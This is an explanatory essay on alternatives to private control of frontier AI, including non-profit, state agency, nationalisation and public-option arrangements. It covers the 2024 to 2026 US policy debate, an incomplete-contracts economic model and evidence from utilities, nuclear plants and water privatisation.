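# Public, non-profit and state control of frontier AI development

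## What are the alternatives to private control of frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few private companies do most of the work of building them. The best known are American: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (through its DeepMind laboratory), Meta, and xAI (founded by Elon Musk). The alternatives under discussion fall into three broad groups. Non-profit bodies could build frontier models or control the companies that build them. Public bodies could build the models, either as an agency of one state or as an organisation shared by several. A state could also take over a private developer in an emergency, temporarily or permanently.

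Public AI usually means AI that public or non-profit bodies build or control, with public access and oversight. *Policy 101*, a primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir from Harvard's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, defines it more broadly to include utility-style regulation of private AI companies. A public option is a narrower idea. It is a publicly provided service that competes with private ones without replacing them, such as a city-owned broadband network.

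### What a frontier developer does and needs

A developer builds a model in stages, starting by gathering a very large collection of text, computer code and images. A training program then has a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) predict the collection piece by piece, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch of predictions to reduce the error. The final values of these numbers are the model weights. The developer then trains the model further, on examples that people have written or rated and on tasks that a computer can grade, so that it follows instructions and works through problems. Staff test the model for useful and dangerous abilities, release it and keep it running for customers, while colleagues start on the next model.

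A model's weights are computer files, so anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model, even without the company that trained it. Making the next model is harder and requires compute, staff, data and capital together.

Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Developers rent much of it from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, so a developer may not own the machines that hold its weights. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out that the leading developers also depend on chip purchases and energy deals. Data comes from the public web, users, paid specialists and licensing deals with publishers.

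Only a small number of staff are critical to frontier AI development. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined a national project with a core team of a few hundred researchers and a trillion-dollar cluster of chips. These are one person's forecasts from 2024, but they illustrate how large the spending on hardware is relative to the size of the team. Developers have to pay for that hardware long before a new model brings in revenue.

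### Four questions about control

Arguments about ownership often conflate four questions: who owns the developer, who appoints its decision-makers, who funds it, and who can stop a project. The answer to each can be a different party.

A company's owner holds title to it and has a claim on its profits. A non-profit has no owner in this sense. It may earn a surplus, but a legal rule called the non-distribution constraint bars it from paying that surplus to those who control it.

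Shareholders of an ordinary company elect its board, and the board hires the chief executive. Ownership and the power to appoint directors can also be separated. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes that states hold shares in AI companies through a separate fund whose votes the law would cap or suspend. The public would then own part of these companies without appointing their directors. By contrast, OpenAI's non-profit foundation and Anthropic's trust appoint directors to companies owned mostly by investors. Both companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

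Investors, customers, donors or taxpayers may fund AI development, but they do not always get a share of ownership in return. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the US government could help to attract investment in AI infrastructure by guaranteeing loans, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. Taxpayers would then bear part of the risk without owning any of the infrastructure. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, then wrote that governments might instead build and own infrastructure and keep the gains. India may end up between these two arrangements. Its government supports domestic developers with public money and compute, and Kalash cites reports that it could take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return.

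The power to stop a project is the most widely spread of the four. A board has it, and a regulator, a court, a legislature that votes the budget or a cloud company that controls the machines may have it too. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model without owning the company; Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials to a way to bypass the model's safeguards, The Cairo Review notes.

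### The arrangements compared

In the table below, a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, such as the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, is a state facility that a company or university runs day to day under contract. A joint international body, such as the European particle-physics laboratory CERN, belongs to several states under a treaty.

Nationalisation transfers ownership of a private company to the state. In an emergency takeover, the state takes control of a private company during a crisis, with or without a change of owner, and usually means the control to be temporary. In soft nationalisation, the state directs a private company through contracts, orders, licences or security rules without owning it.

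The entries describe the usual form of each arrangement. National law and individual charters change the details.

| Arrangement | Who owns the developer | Who appoints its decision-makers | Who pays | Who can stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated company | Private shareholders | Shareholders, through the board | Investors, lenders, customers | Board; regulator, within its legal powers; courts |
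| Public benefit corporation | Private shareholders | Shareholders, but directors must also weigh the public purpose | Investors, lenders, customers | Board; regulator; courts |
| Non-profit-controlled company | Investors and staff, often with the non-profit as part-owner | The non-profit's board | Investors, customers, sometimes donors | Non-profit's board; company's board; regulator; courts |
| Non-profit laboratory | Nobody; the non-distribution constraint applies | Its own board, which often chooses its successors | Donors, grants, fees | Board; large donors, by withholding money; regulator; courts |
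| State agency | The state | President or ministers, sometimes with the legislature's consent | Taxpayers | Government; legislature, through law and budget; courts |
| Contractor-operated state laboratory | The state owns the site and equipment | The contractor, usually with the government's approval | Taxpayers | Sponsoring agency; legislature, through the budget |
| Joint international body | Member states together | A council of member states | Member states' contributions | Council; in practice also the host state or a large contributor |
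| Minority state shareholding | Private shareholders, with the state holding a small part | Shareholders; the state's votes may be few or none | Investors and customers, plus any public money or compute | Board; regulator; the state's shares alone do not suffice |
| Soft nationalisation | Private shareholders | Shareholders, through the board | Investors and customers, with the state often a major customer | Board; government, through orders, licences and contracts |
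| Emergency takeover (temporary) | Often still the private shareholders | The state, directly or through an administrator | Company revenue and taxpayers; compensation may be due | Government; courts, if the takeover is unlawful |
| Permanent nationalisation | The state | Government, directly or through a state-appointed board | Taxpayers and customers; compensation to former owners | Government; legislature; courts |

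A public option does not have a row because several arrangements could supply one, among them a state agency and a contractor-operated laboratory.

The rows on state control blur into one another, and writers disagree over where nationalisation begins. Kalash counts subsidies, procurement, export controls and small shareholdings as part of it, and therefore thinks it has already begun. The Cairo Review reserves "hard" nationalisation for the far end of a scale. The scale starts with visibility, which the state gains through reporting duties and model tests. The next stage is conditional permission, in which the state controls some training runs or releases. The third is operational integration, in which a company does classified work and gives the government priority. Private shareholders could own the developer at all three stages.

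For China, the same article instead uses the term "state steering". Beijing can shape private laboratories through model registration, procurement, compute allocation and Communist Party channels, so it has less need to seize them.

The Defense Production Act of 1950, an American statute that comes up throughout the debate, lets the president give government orders priority and direct some industrial production. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used it to require developers to report safety-test results and large computing clusters. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) raises the possibility that the executive branch could use the act far more broadly, to bring development into a single project under its direct control.

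### How the debate developed

OpenAI started as an alternative to corporate control. Its founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that did not need to make a financial return, and said they wanted "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders" (OpenAI, 2015). Altman, Musk, Amazon Web Services and other donors committed $1 billion. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years, but this was before training runs became very large. OpenAI later moved its main work into a company that could take outside investment.

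State control attracted much less attention until 4 June 2024, when Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript. He forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. AGI has no settled definition, but usually means AI that equals or surpasses people at all intellectual tasks; superintelligence is AI much more capable than any person. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) criticised the manuscript's assumptions about the pace of progress.

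He did not insist on nationalisation. *Situational Awareness* describes a relationship like the one between the Defense Department and Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture of cloud companies, AI developers and the government, which the developers would join more or less voluntarily. Most versions of these arrangements would count as soft nationalisation in the table.

Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, took up a similar idea. Its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024), published on 19 November 2024, made 32 recommendations. The first, as the trade publication MeriTalk reported, was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commissioners approved the report unanimously, according to Cleveland (2024), in *Opening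 Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*. The comparison with the wartime atomic bomb programme conveys urgency and scale but leaves ownership unsettled, because private contractors built and ran many of the Manhattan Project's plants.

Company executives began to talk openly about nationalisation in early 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Sam Altman was renegotiating OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon when he took questions on X. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) describes his general position as deference to elected government over unelected companies, although he also called the government's treatment of Anthropic a frightening precedent. In remarks that Futurism quotes from the same period, he said that he had long thought it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project,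 but that this did not seem very likely on the current course.

Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, spoke more bluntly. He told a Washington summit hosted by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that an industry that took away white-collar jobs and refused to serve the military should expect the state to nationalise its technology. *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he feared a "horseshoe effect", with left and right agreeing on nationalisation and little else. Karp was warning against this outcome and had a commercial interest in it, since Palantir's products run on other companies' frontier models, including Claude. Altman's remark was closer to a preference, though he offered no plan.

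By the summer, discussion had turned to public shareholdings in AI companies. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in June, in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*, that Altman had met the Vermont senator to discuss public ownership of AI. Altman also suggested to the US government that it take 5 per cent of OpenAI, on condition that Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta hand over similar stakes, according to a Financial Times account summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. On regulation, Khan (2026) recounts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that in the first days of June the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, while two members of Congress, one from each party, were circulating a draft bill.

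Later pieces called outright for state ownership. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, not the senator, 2026) called for it only if investors lose faith in the two companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), published four days before the midterm elections, set no such condition.

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. From January 2027 the party can open investigations, bargain over spending and block the president's nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026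 U.S. midterm election means*). According to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (AsiaOne, 2026), the party also plans many AI bills, after a Republican Congress that passed no restrictions on AI.

The two most drastic AI bills before Congress deal much more with stopping projects than with who owns them. Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, an opinion piece hostile to both, describes their terms. One would freeze the construction and upgrading of large AI data centres until Congress passed a list of protections. The other would permanently ban superintelligence, and would pause work on any AI system trained with 10^25 or more arithmetical operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. Companies in breach would forfeit their intellectual property and assets, which is the closest either bill comes to changing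 ownership. The second bill has had no hearing or vote in either house.

President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and he has repeatedly argued that the United States could lose its lead over China if it regulates AI. Senator Sanders, who sponsors both bills in the Senate, told McQue (2026) in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* that he still thought the president was open to persuasion on AI safety because "he changes his mind every day".

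## Why would ownership matter if AI companies can be regulated?

Senator Sanders's two AI bills would restrict developers but mostly leave their owners in place. Governments treat airlines, banks and drug makers in much the same way. Anyone who wants public or non-profit ownership of frontier AI therefore has to name something an owner can do that a regulator cannot.

### Decisions that no rule covers

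Economists who study government contracting argue that ownership matters because contracts are incomplete. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private supplier. If a contract could cover every eventuality, the choice would make no difference, because the government could demand the same conduct from a public or private provider. But real contracts leave gaps, and the owner of the prison, hospital or laboratory decides what happens in them. Economists call this power the residual right of control.

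Regulation leaves gaps too. In a footnote, Hart and colleagues point out that one can treat any regulatory policy as an incomplete contract. An AI safety law can specify which tests a developer must run and what it must report, but it cannot list every shortcut the developer's engineers may find next year. The owner will decide whether to take the shortcuts that the law doesn't cover.

In the model, an operator can work on cutting costs, which usually lowers quality, and on improving the service. The government and the operator cannot specify either change in advance. To see how ownership affects the operator's choices, suppose that an AI developer can spend 40 on finding a way to lower its running costs by 50, a gain of 10. The cut, perhaps less safety testing, harms the public by 25. The developer can also spend 10 on an innovation worth 40 to the public.

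A private owner makes the cut without asking anyone. The government might offer money to stop it, but by then the owner has already spent the 40. Giving up the cut would cost the owner 50 and spare the public only 25, so they cannot strike a deal. The owner earns nothing from the innovation, however, until the government agrees to pay for it. Hart and colleagues assume that they split its value evenly, so the owner receives 20 for an effort of 10.

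A public manager needs the government's consent for both changes and has less bargaining power, because the government can appoint someone else and still use much of the manager's idea. If only 40 per cent of the value depends on the manager, the two sides bargain over 16 of the innovation's 40, and the manager gets half of that, or 8. The cost cut is worth 25 to the government after subtracting the harm, so by the same calculation the manager gets 5.

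| | Private owner | Public manager |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's return on the cost cut | 50 − 40 = 10, so the owner makes it | 5 − 40 = −35, so the manager does not |
| Operator's return on the innovation | 20 − 10 = 10, so the owner innovates | 8 − 10 = −2, so the manager does not |
| Net result for society | 10 − 25 + 40 − 10 = 15 | 0 |

Private ownership is better by 15. But if the harm from the cut exceeds 40, the private result falls below zero, and a public manager who changes nothing is better. The ranking also depends on how easily the government can replace the manager. If 60 per cent of the value depended on the manager, the manager's share of the innovation would rise to 12, enough to justify the effort, and public ownership would yield 30.

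In the paper's notation, *e* and *i* are the efforts put into cutting costs and into innovation, *c* is the saving from cost-cutting, *b* is the harm it does, *β* is the value of the innovation and *λ* is the fraction of the value that depends on the manager. The private owner maximises *c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i*, and the public manager maximises *½λ[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i*. The private owner therefore ignores the harm, while the public manager takes it into account but receives only a fraction *½λ* of any gain. As a result, private operators always have lower costs in this model, but their quality may be higher or lower.

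Hart and colleagues thought that private companies should make weapons, because a government can test a weapon against written requirements and because innovation in weapons matters so much. But they thought the government itself should command armed forces and hold nuclear weapons. A private holder could threaten to withhold the weapons in an emergency, or even to use them. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss him at once, but it couldn't dismiss a private company until the company broke its contract, which might be too late.

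Frontier AI fits both descriptions. Innovation is central to it, and customers can check whether a model writes working code. But the company that makes the model usually also keeps the weights and runs the system, and nobody has written a test that shows a model will behave safely in every situation.

The model has limits when applied to AI because it treats the government as the only buyer, whereas AI developers have many customers who can switch to a competitor. Hart and colleagues accept that competition strengthens the case for private supply when buyers can judge quality. Competition should discourage quality cuts that customers notice, but it does much less to protect people who are not customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack that an AI model helped someone carry out.

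In *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, other economists instead attribute the public manager's weak incentives to soft budgets, meaning that a government tends to cover a public body's overspending. On this account, a state laboratory could have weak incentives even if its scientists were irreplaceable.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025), Dean Ball, later the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a way to fill the gaps in regulation without changing who owns AI companies. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers against safety standards. Joining would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. A specialist body could revise its standards faster than a legislature can amend a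 statute, and each revision would leave fewer decisions to the owner.

The legal protection is also the weak point of Ball's scheme. A company that expects to pay damages has to consider some of the harm it causes, so the threat of lawsuits has part of the effect that public ownership has in the model. The scheme would remove some of that pressure from developers that get certified. This is worthwhile only if the certifiers are strict, but a developer that finds them too strict can decline to join.

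### Non-profits and trust

Making a developer a non-profit would change its incentives without putting the state in charge. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann set out the usual argument for non-profits in 1980. When buyers or donors cannot judge what they are getting, a for-profit supplier can give them less than it promised and keep the difference. A non-profit's managers have less reason to cheat, because a rule known as the non-distribution constraint stops them from pocketing the savings.

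Hansmann called the underlying problem contract failure. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of famine relief, where a donor who pays for food in a distant country cannot easily check whether it arrives. Nursing care raises a similar difficulty. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) built on the rule that a non-profit cannot pay its profits to the people who control it, and explained why an entrepreneur would still choose to found one.

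The argument applies fairly well to AI. A customer can compare two models' answers but cannot see how carefully each developer tested for dangerous abilities or guarded the weights. In the worked example, the head of a non-profit could not take home the 10 that the harmful cut saved. The same rule would also stop the head from taking home any of the innovation's value, so it could weaken the incentive to innovate.

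Critics doubt that the constraint earns non-profits as much trust as Hansmann supposed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) argues that buyers now have far more information than they used to, such as university rankings. It adds that most dental practices are for-profit, although patients can hardly judge the work. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and concludes that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy. It argues that Hansmann's followers are wrong to compare what a non-profit manager and a for-profit manager would each gain by cheating.

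Hansmann explained why buyers and donors might trust a non-profit, but many of the people a dangerous AI model could hurt are neither. The non-distribution constraint removes one motive for putting these people at risk, but a non-profit can still neglect their safety in order to grow or to reach a scientific goal first. Schneier and Sanders say that people who feared unrestrained corporate development founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that market incentives then co-opted them. Whether OpenAI's non-profit parent could have prevented this depends on its particular powers.

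### Who has the right to decide

Some advocates of public control would object to private control even if the companies were careful, because they think decisions with such large effects on work, war and public debate should belong to people whom voters can remove. Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, makes this argument in The Nation's *AI for the People*. He rejects a future in which technology companies' owners define progress by their own wealth. But his remedies are laws and taxes, and he supports a one-off 5 per cent tax on California's billionaires. Rules set by an elected legislature are already a form of democratic control, so this argument does not by itself show that public ownership is needed.

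Spencer Ackerman, a national-security journalist, thinks ownership matters even if AI companies can be regulated. In his column for the news site Zeteo on 30 October 2026, he attacked a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is an overstatement, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms lawful.

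His argument about secrecy is stronger. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Because outsiders cannot see into the laboratories, they have to guess whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors before the companies sell shares to the public.

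Some readers took the column for a call to bail the companies out. Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing, that control of AI was a question of sovereignty, and that the Defense Production Act could serve as the lever. The US Constitution requires compensation when the state takes private property, so giving the owners nothing would face a serious legal obstacle. The sovereignty argument does not depend on withholding compensation. If AI is a weapon of mass destruction, as Ackerman calls it, the reasoning of Hart and colleagues about nuclear arms supports him. Secrecy is a harder problem for him. Nationalisation would let the government see into the laboratories, but the public might see no more than before, because states do not usually publish what happens in their weapons laboratories.

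In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against every kind of state ownership. His economic argument is that nobody knows in advance which technical approach will succeed. Competing firms find out by trying many, whereas officials would have to choose, which he says gives companies reason to spend their effort on pleasing politicians. He cites OECD reports which found that state-owned enterprises suffer from politically motivated interference and can become channels for patronage. In a recent American case, the Trump administration used the government's special share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

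Thierer worries most about speech. People increasingly get information through AI models, so a government that controlled the models could favour some views and suppress others. He points to Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over comedians' jokes about the president. A state that owned the main AI developers could control their models' output directly, without needing such threats.

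Part of Thierer's historical evidence also counts against regulation. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to identify the public's interest with that of the existing companies. Kahn later helped abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had set fares and routes for American airlines. Those airlines were private companies, so the episode shows that an industry can capture its regulator while remaining privately owned. Thierer therefore prefers general laws and broad taxes to a dedicated AI agency. General laws give companies fewer officials to influence, but they leave more of the gaps that Hart and colleagues describe.

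The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why private ownership can restrain a government. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball recounts that the Defense Department agreed in June 2024 to use Claude in classified work under restrictions, including ones on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 with much the same limits, then decided they were too onerous. When Anthropic refused to give way on these two, the department labelled Claude a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using it in at least some of their work. Anthropic could refuse because it was a separate party to a contract, whereas the head of a state laboratory who refused the same request could expect to lose the job.

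Whether that is a defect depends on whether one distrusts the government or the company more. Elected officials have a better claim than executives to decide military policy, and a company that can refuse to assist with surveillance can also refuse something the public needs. Hart and colleagues first assume that the government acts for society as a whole. When they drop that assumption, the result depends on the kind of misconduct. Corrupt politicians privatise too much, because a private buyer will pay a larger bribe, while politicians who want to reward supporters with jobs keep too much under public ownership.

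### A public competitor

A public option would avoid the choice between a state monopoly and private control. The journalist Ezra Klein proposed one in the New York Times on 31 May 2026. According to New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), a Claude-generated summary of the column, he wants a publicly controlled frontier model and subsidised compute for universities and public agencies. He also wants the government to fund new public datasets and promise to buy AI-based solutions to public problems, as it promised to buy Covid vaccines in 2020. He complains that politicians talk about preventing harm but seldom about what they want AI to do.

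A public model would put pressure on private companies by giving users something to compare them with. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* likens such a model to the postal service, because it would guarantee access for everyone and set a standard that private services have to match. If the public model charged little and kept no record of its users' conversations, a company that charged more and sold its users' data would have to explain why. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, prefer a public model to a government shareholding, although they do not oppose a shareholding outright. In Mother Jones' *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026), B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, a policy research organisation, is similarly less interested in a share of the large companies' revenue than in open-source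 tools that let other people build their own models.

The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* doubts that the government would build and run a public model well. A future administration could insist on union labour or American-made equipment in its data centres, which would raise costs and delay construction. Designers would also have to decide which sources and values the model should favour, and the answers might change with each election. The public manager in the worked example also performs poorly, but by doing nothing new. A public model that fell far behind would put no pressure on other developers.

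These objections are less serious for a public option than for a monopoly. Users who found the government's model slow or slanted could keep using a private one, and the main loss would be taxpayers' money. Whether a public developer could stay close enough to the frontier to serve as a standard depends on its budget, staff and design.

Even a good public model would set a standard only for what users can see, such as price, privacy and the quality of answers. Users mostly cannot see how carefully a company handles dangerous abilities, and a cheap public rival could even push private companies to save money on safety work. A public option is therefore a better answer to high prices and unequal access than to the harmful cost-cutting in the economic model of Hart and colleagues.

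### What the public has already contributed

Another argument for public ownership is that the public built AI and should therefore own it. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this argument. Senator Bernie Sanders makes a similar one, citing the books, songs, journalism, computer code and research from which the models learned. He therefore proposes that the largest AI companies give half their shares to a public fund. Klein's column gives the more specific example of AI systems that predict protein shapes, which learned from the Protein Data Bank, a scientific archive publicly funded since the 1970s.

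Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) argues that public support for AI does not entitle the state to a share of it, because "influence does not create ownership". Every invention draws on earlier ones, and if a state could claim part of whatever its roads, schools and laboratories helped produce, it could claim part of almost everything. The government paid for the Protein Data Bank so that anyone could use it, and did not ask for shares in return.

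The argument treats two groups of contributors as one. Taxpayers funded research, while writers, artists and programmers produced the text and images used to train AI models. The second group may have a claim to payment for the use of their work, but a government shareholding would not necessarily send them any money. Many of them also live outside the United States, and the argument includes no reason for the US government to collect on their behalf. Past contributions are a better reason for taxes or licence fees than for a seat on the board.

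The state's claim to ownership is much stronger when it sets its terms before it pays. Jacobin also argues that if taxpayers rescue the AI industry after a crash, they should receive ownership in exchange. A company that accepts public money on that condition has agreed to give up some ownership. In Reason's example, by contrast, the Trump administration took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel partly in return for grants that the government had already promised.

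### What regulators can find out

Thierer's general laws and Ball's certifiers both depend on accurate information about what developers are doing. A law against a practice does little if nobody outside the company knows about it. Regulators usually know less about a model than the company that built it. They may not know which tests the company dropped, what the staff found before release or how a newer model behaves inside the laboratory.

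This makes the case for ownership stronger than it is in the 1997 model. Hart and colleagues assume that the government can see the harmful cut but cannot prove it in court. They also rule out cuts whose harm exceeds the gross saving, which was 50 in the worked example. If the harm were 500, as it might be with a catastrophic risk, a government that knew about the cut could ban it or pay the owner slightly more than 50 to give it up, but a government that did not know would do nothing.

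On-site inspectors do not always solve the problem. Hart and colleagues describe a New Jersey detention centre that the company ESMOR ran for the US immigration service in the 1990s. Immigration officials worked on the premises, but ESMOR told its guards not to share information with them. The officials also failed to use their enforcement powers.

A state that owned an AI developer could read its files, question its researchers and replace its managers. It would still need experts who could understand the files, and managers of a state laboratory can also hide bad news from ministers. A legislature could give a regulator access to the same files and the money to hire some of the same experts. An owner could still act faster, because it can halt a project on suspicion alone, while a regulator may first have to show that the company broke a rule. The law can reduce that advantage too, as it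 did when the US government restricted access to Fable 5. If a regulator had the access, the staff and the power to stop work early, state ownership would add little to safety, though without it the profits would still go to private shareholders.

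## Are public and non-profit operators safer in other industries?

Power plants, hospitals, water utilities and nursing homes have several kinds of owner, so researchers can compare how those owners behave under the same rules. Hart and colleagues' model predicts that private owners will make more harmful cost cuts than public managers. But the best American comparison of public and private operators found that public ones broke safety and pollution rules slightly more often. Non-profits have a better record, mainly in nursing care.

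### Do public operators obey the rules?

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared American public bodies with private companies that do the same work. For the Clean Air Act, which limits air pollution, it used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, which limits contaminants and makes utilities test their water, it used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Public bodies owned 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the water utilities.

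They expected public bodies to break the law more often, partly because compliance is harder for them. A company can usually pass the price of new equipment on to its customers, but a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise charges or budgets. Penalties are also less of a threat to public bodies. A regulator can fine a company heavily or threaten its licence, but a fine on a city's water utility falls on the same public that the regulator serves, and the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the US Navy.

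Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption through legislation. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal had argued in 1977 that people who want more regulation may need to leave daily management in private hands.

Konisky and Teodoro used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The factors they held constant included the state, the year, local incomes and each facility's past violations.

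| Outcome | Public operators compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any Clean Air Act violation in a year | 1 percentage point more likely, about 9 per cent above the average | Yes |
| Serious Clean Air Act violation in a year | 1 percentage point more likely, about 20 per cent above the average | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 0.02 more a year, 14 per cent above the average | Yes |
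| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 0.18 more a year, 29 per cent above the average | Yes |
| Any sanction after a Clean Air Act violation | About 1 per cent less likely | No |
| Financial penalty after a Clean Air Act violation | About 20 per cent less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The gaps in compliance are all in the same direction, but most are small in absolute terms. The largest is in monitoring violations, which happen when staff take too few water samples, analyse them badly or report problems late. Konisky and Teodoro think these violations are better evidence about the effects of ownership than health violations are, because a utility's water source may be polluted through no fault of its managers.

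The evidence on punishment is weaker. Konisky and Teodoro report a p-value of 0.18 for the gap in formal action against water utilities. They argue that statistical significance matters less because they had nearly every recorded case, not a sample, but chance could still have produced the gap. The difference in Clean Air Act violations was also no longer significant when they extended the analysis from power plants and hospitals to all large polluters. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the larger group.

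Local governments owned 3,605 of the 3,797 public water utilities, so the results mostly describe towns and cities. The federal government owned 73 of these utilities and only 15 of the power plants. Konisky and Teodoro did not measure the political costs they think explain the difference.

Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec's earlier analysis of drinking-water violations (2008) concluded that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro reply that it did show several differences between public and private systems, and that its results broadly agree with theirs after allowing for the different methods. Konisky has warned against treating his and Teodoro's findings as a simple case for privatisation, which can reduce accountability. He suggested stronger incentives and more help for public bodies instead, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private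 to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

### When safety pays the owner

Private owners have less reason to neglect safety when an unsafe event quickly costs them money. From the late 1990s, as many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Utilities had generally been able to recover their costs through regulated prices, but the new owners sold electricity at market prices and lost income whenever a reactor stopped. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

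Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that were not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected all reactors alike. She found that safety improved after the sales, although the sold reactors were producing more electricity. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had estimated this increase in output at 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

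In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) describes reductions in unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. She attributes the reductions to the large profits from a running reactor, which gave its owner a strong reason to maintain it well and avoid a shutdown. That reason depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. It may disappear when a plant is about to close anyway, since the owner has little future income to protect.

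Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the effect of the sales on unplanned emergency shutdowns and corrected what they considered errors in data and method. The effect became much smaller, and it was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a comment on their paper in the same journal volume. The two sides disagree about whether the sales made reactors safer, but neither reports that they made them more dangerous.

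Hausman compared private companies under price regulation with private companies in a competitive market, so her research does not test public ownership. The word "public" in "public utility" refers to the service, and most of the utilities that sold reactors belonged to private investors.

Argentina's water reforms offer a more direct comparison with public provision. During the 1990s about 30 per cent of the country's municipalities privatised their water companies. *Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2005) used difference-in-differences to compare deaths of children under five in those municipalities with deaths in the rest, where public companies or non-profit co-operatives supplied most of the water.

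Child mortality fell 8 per cent in the municipalities that privatised and 26 per cent in the poorest of them. Deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases, which dirty water can spread, fell significantly, while deaths from causes unrelated to water did not, so better hospitals or rising incomes are less likely to explain the result. The municipalities did not privatise at random, but the economists argue that party politics influenced the decision more than trends in child health did.

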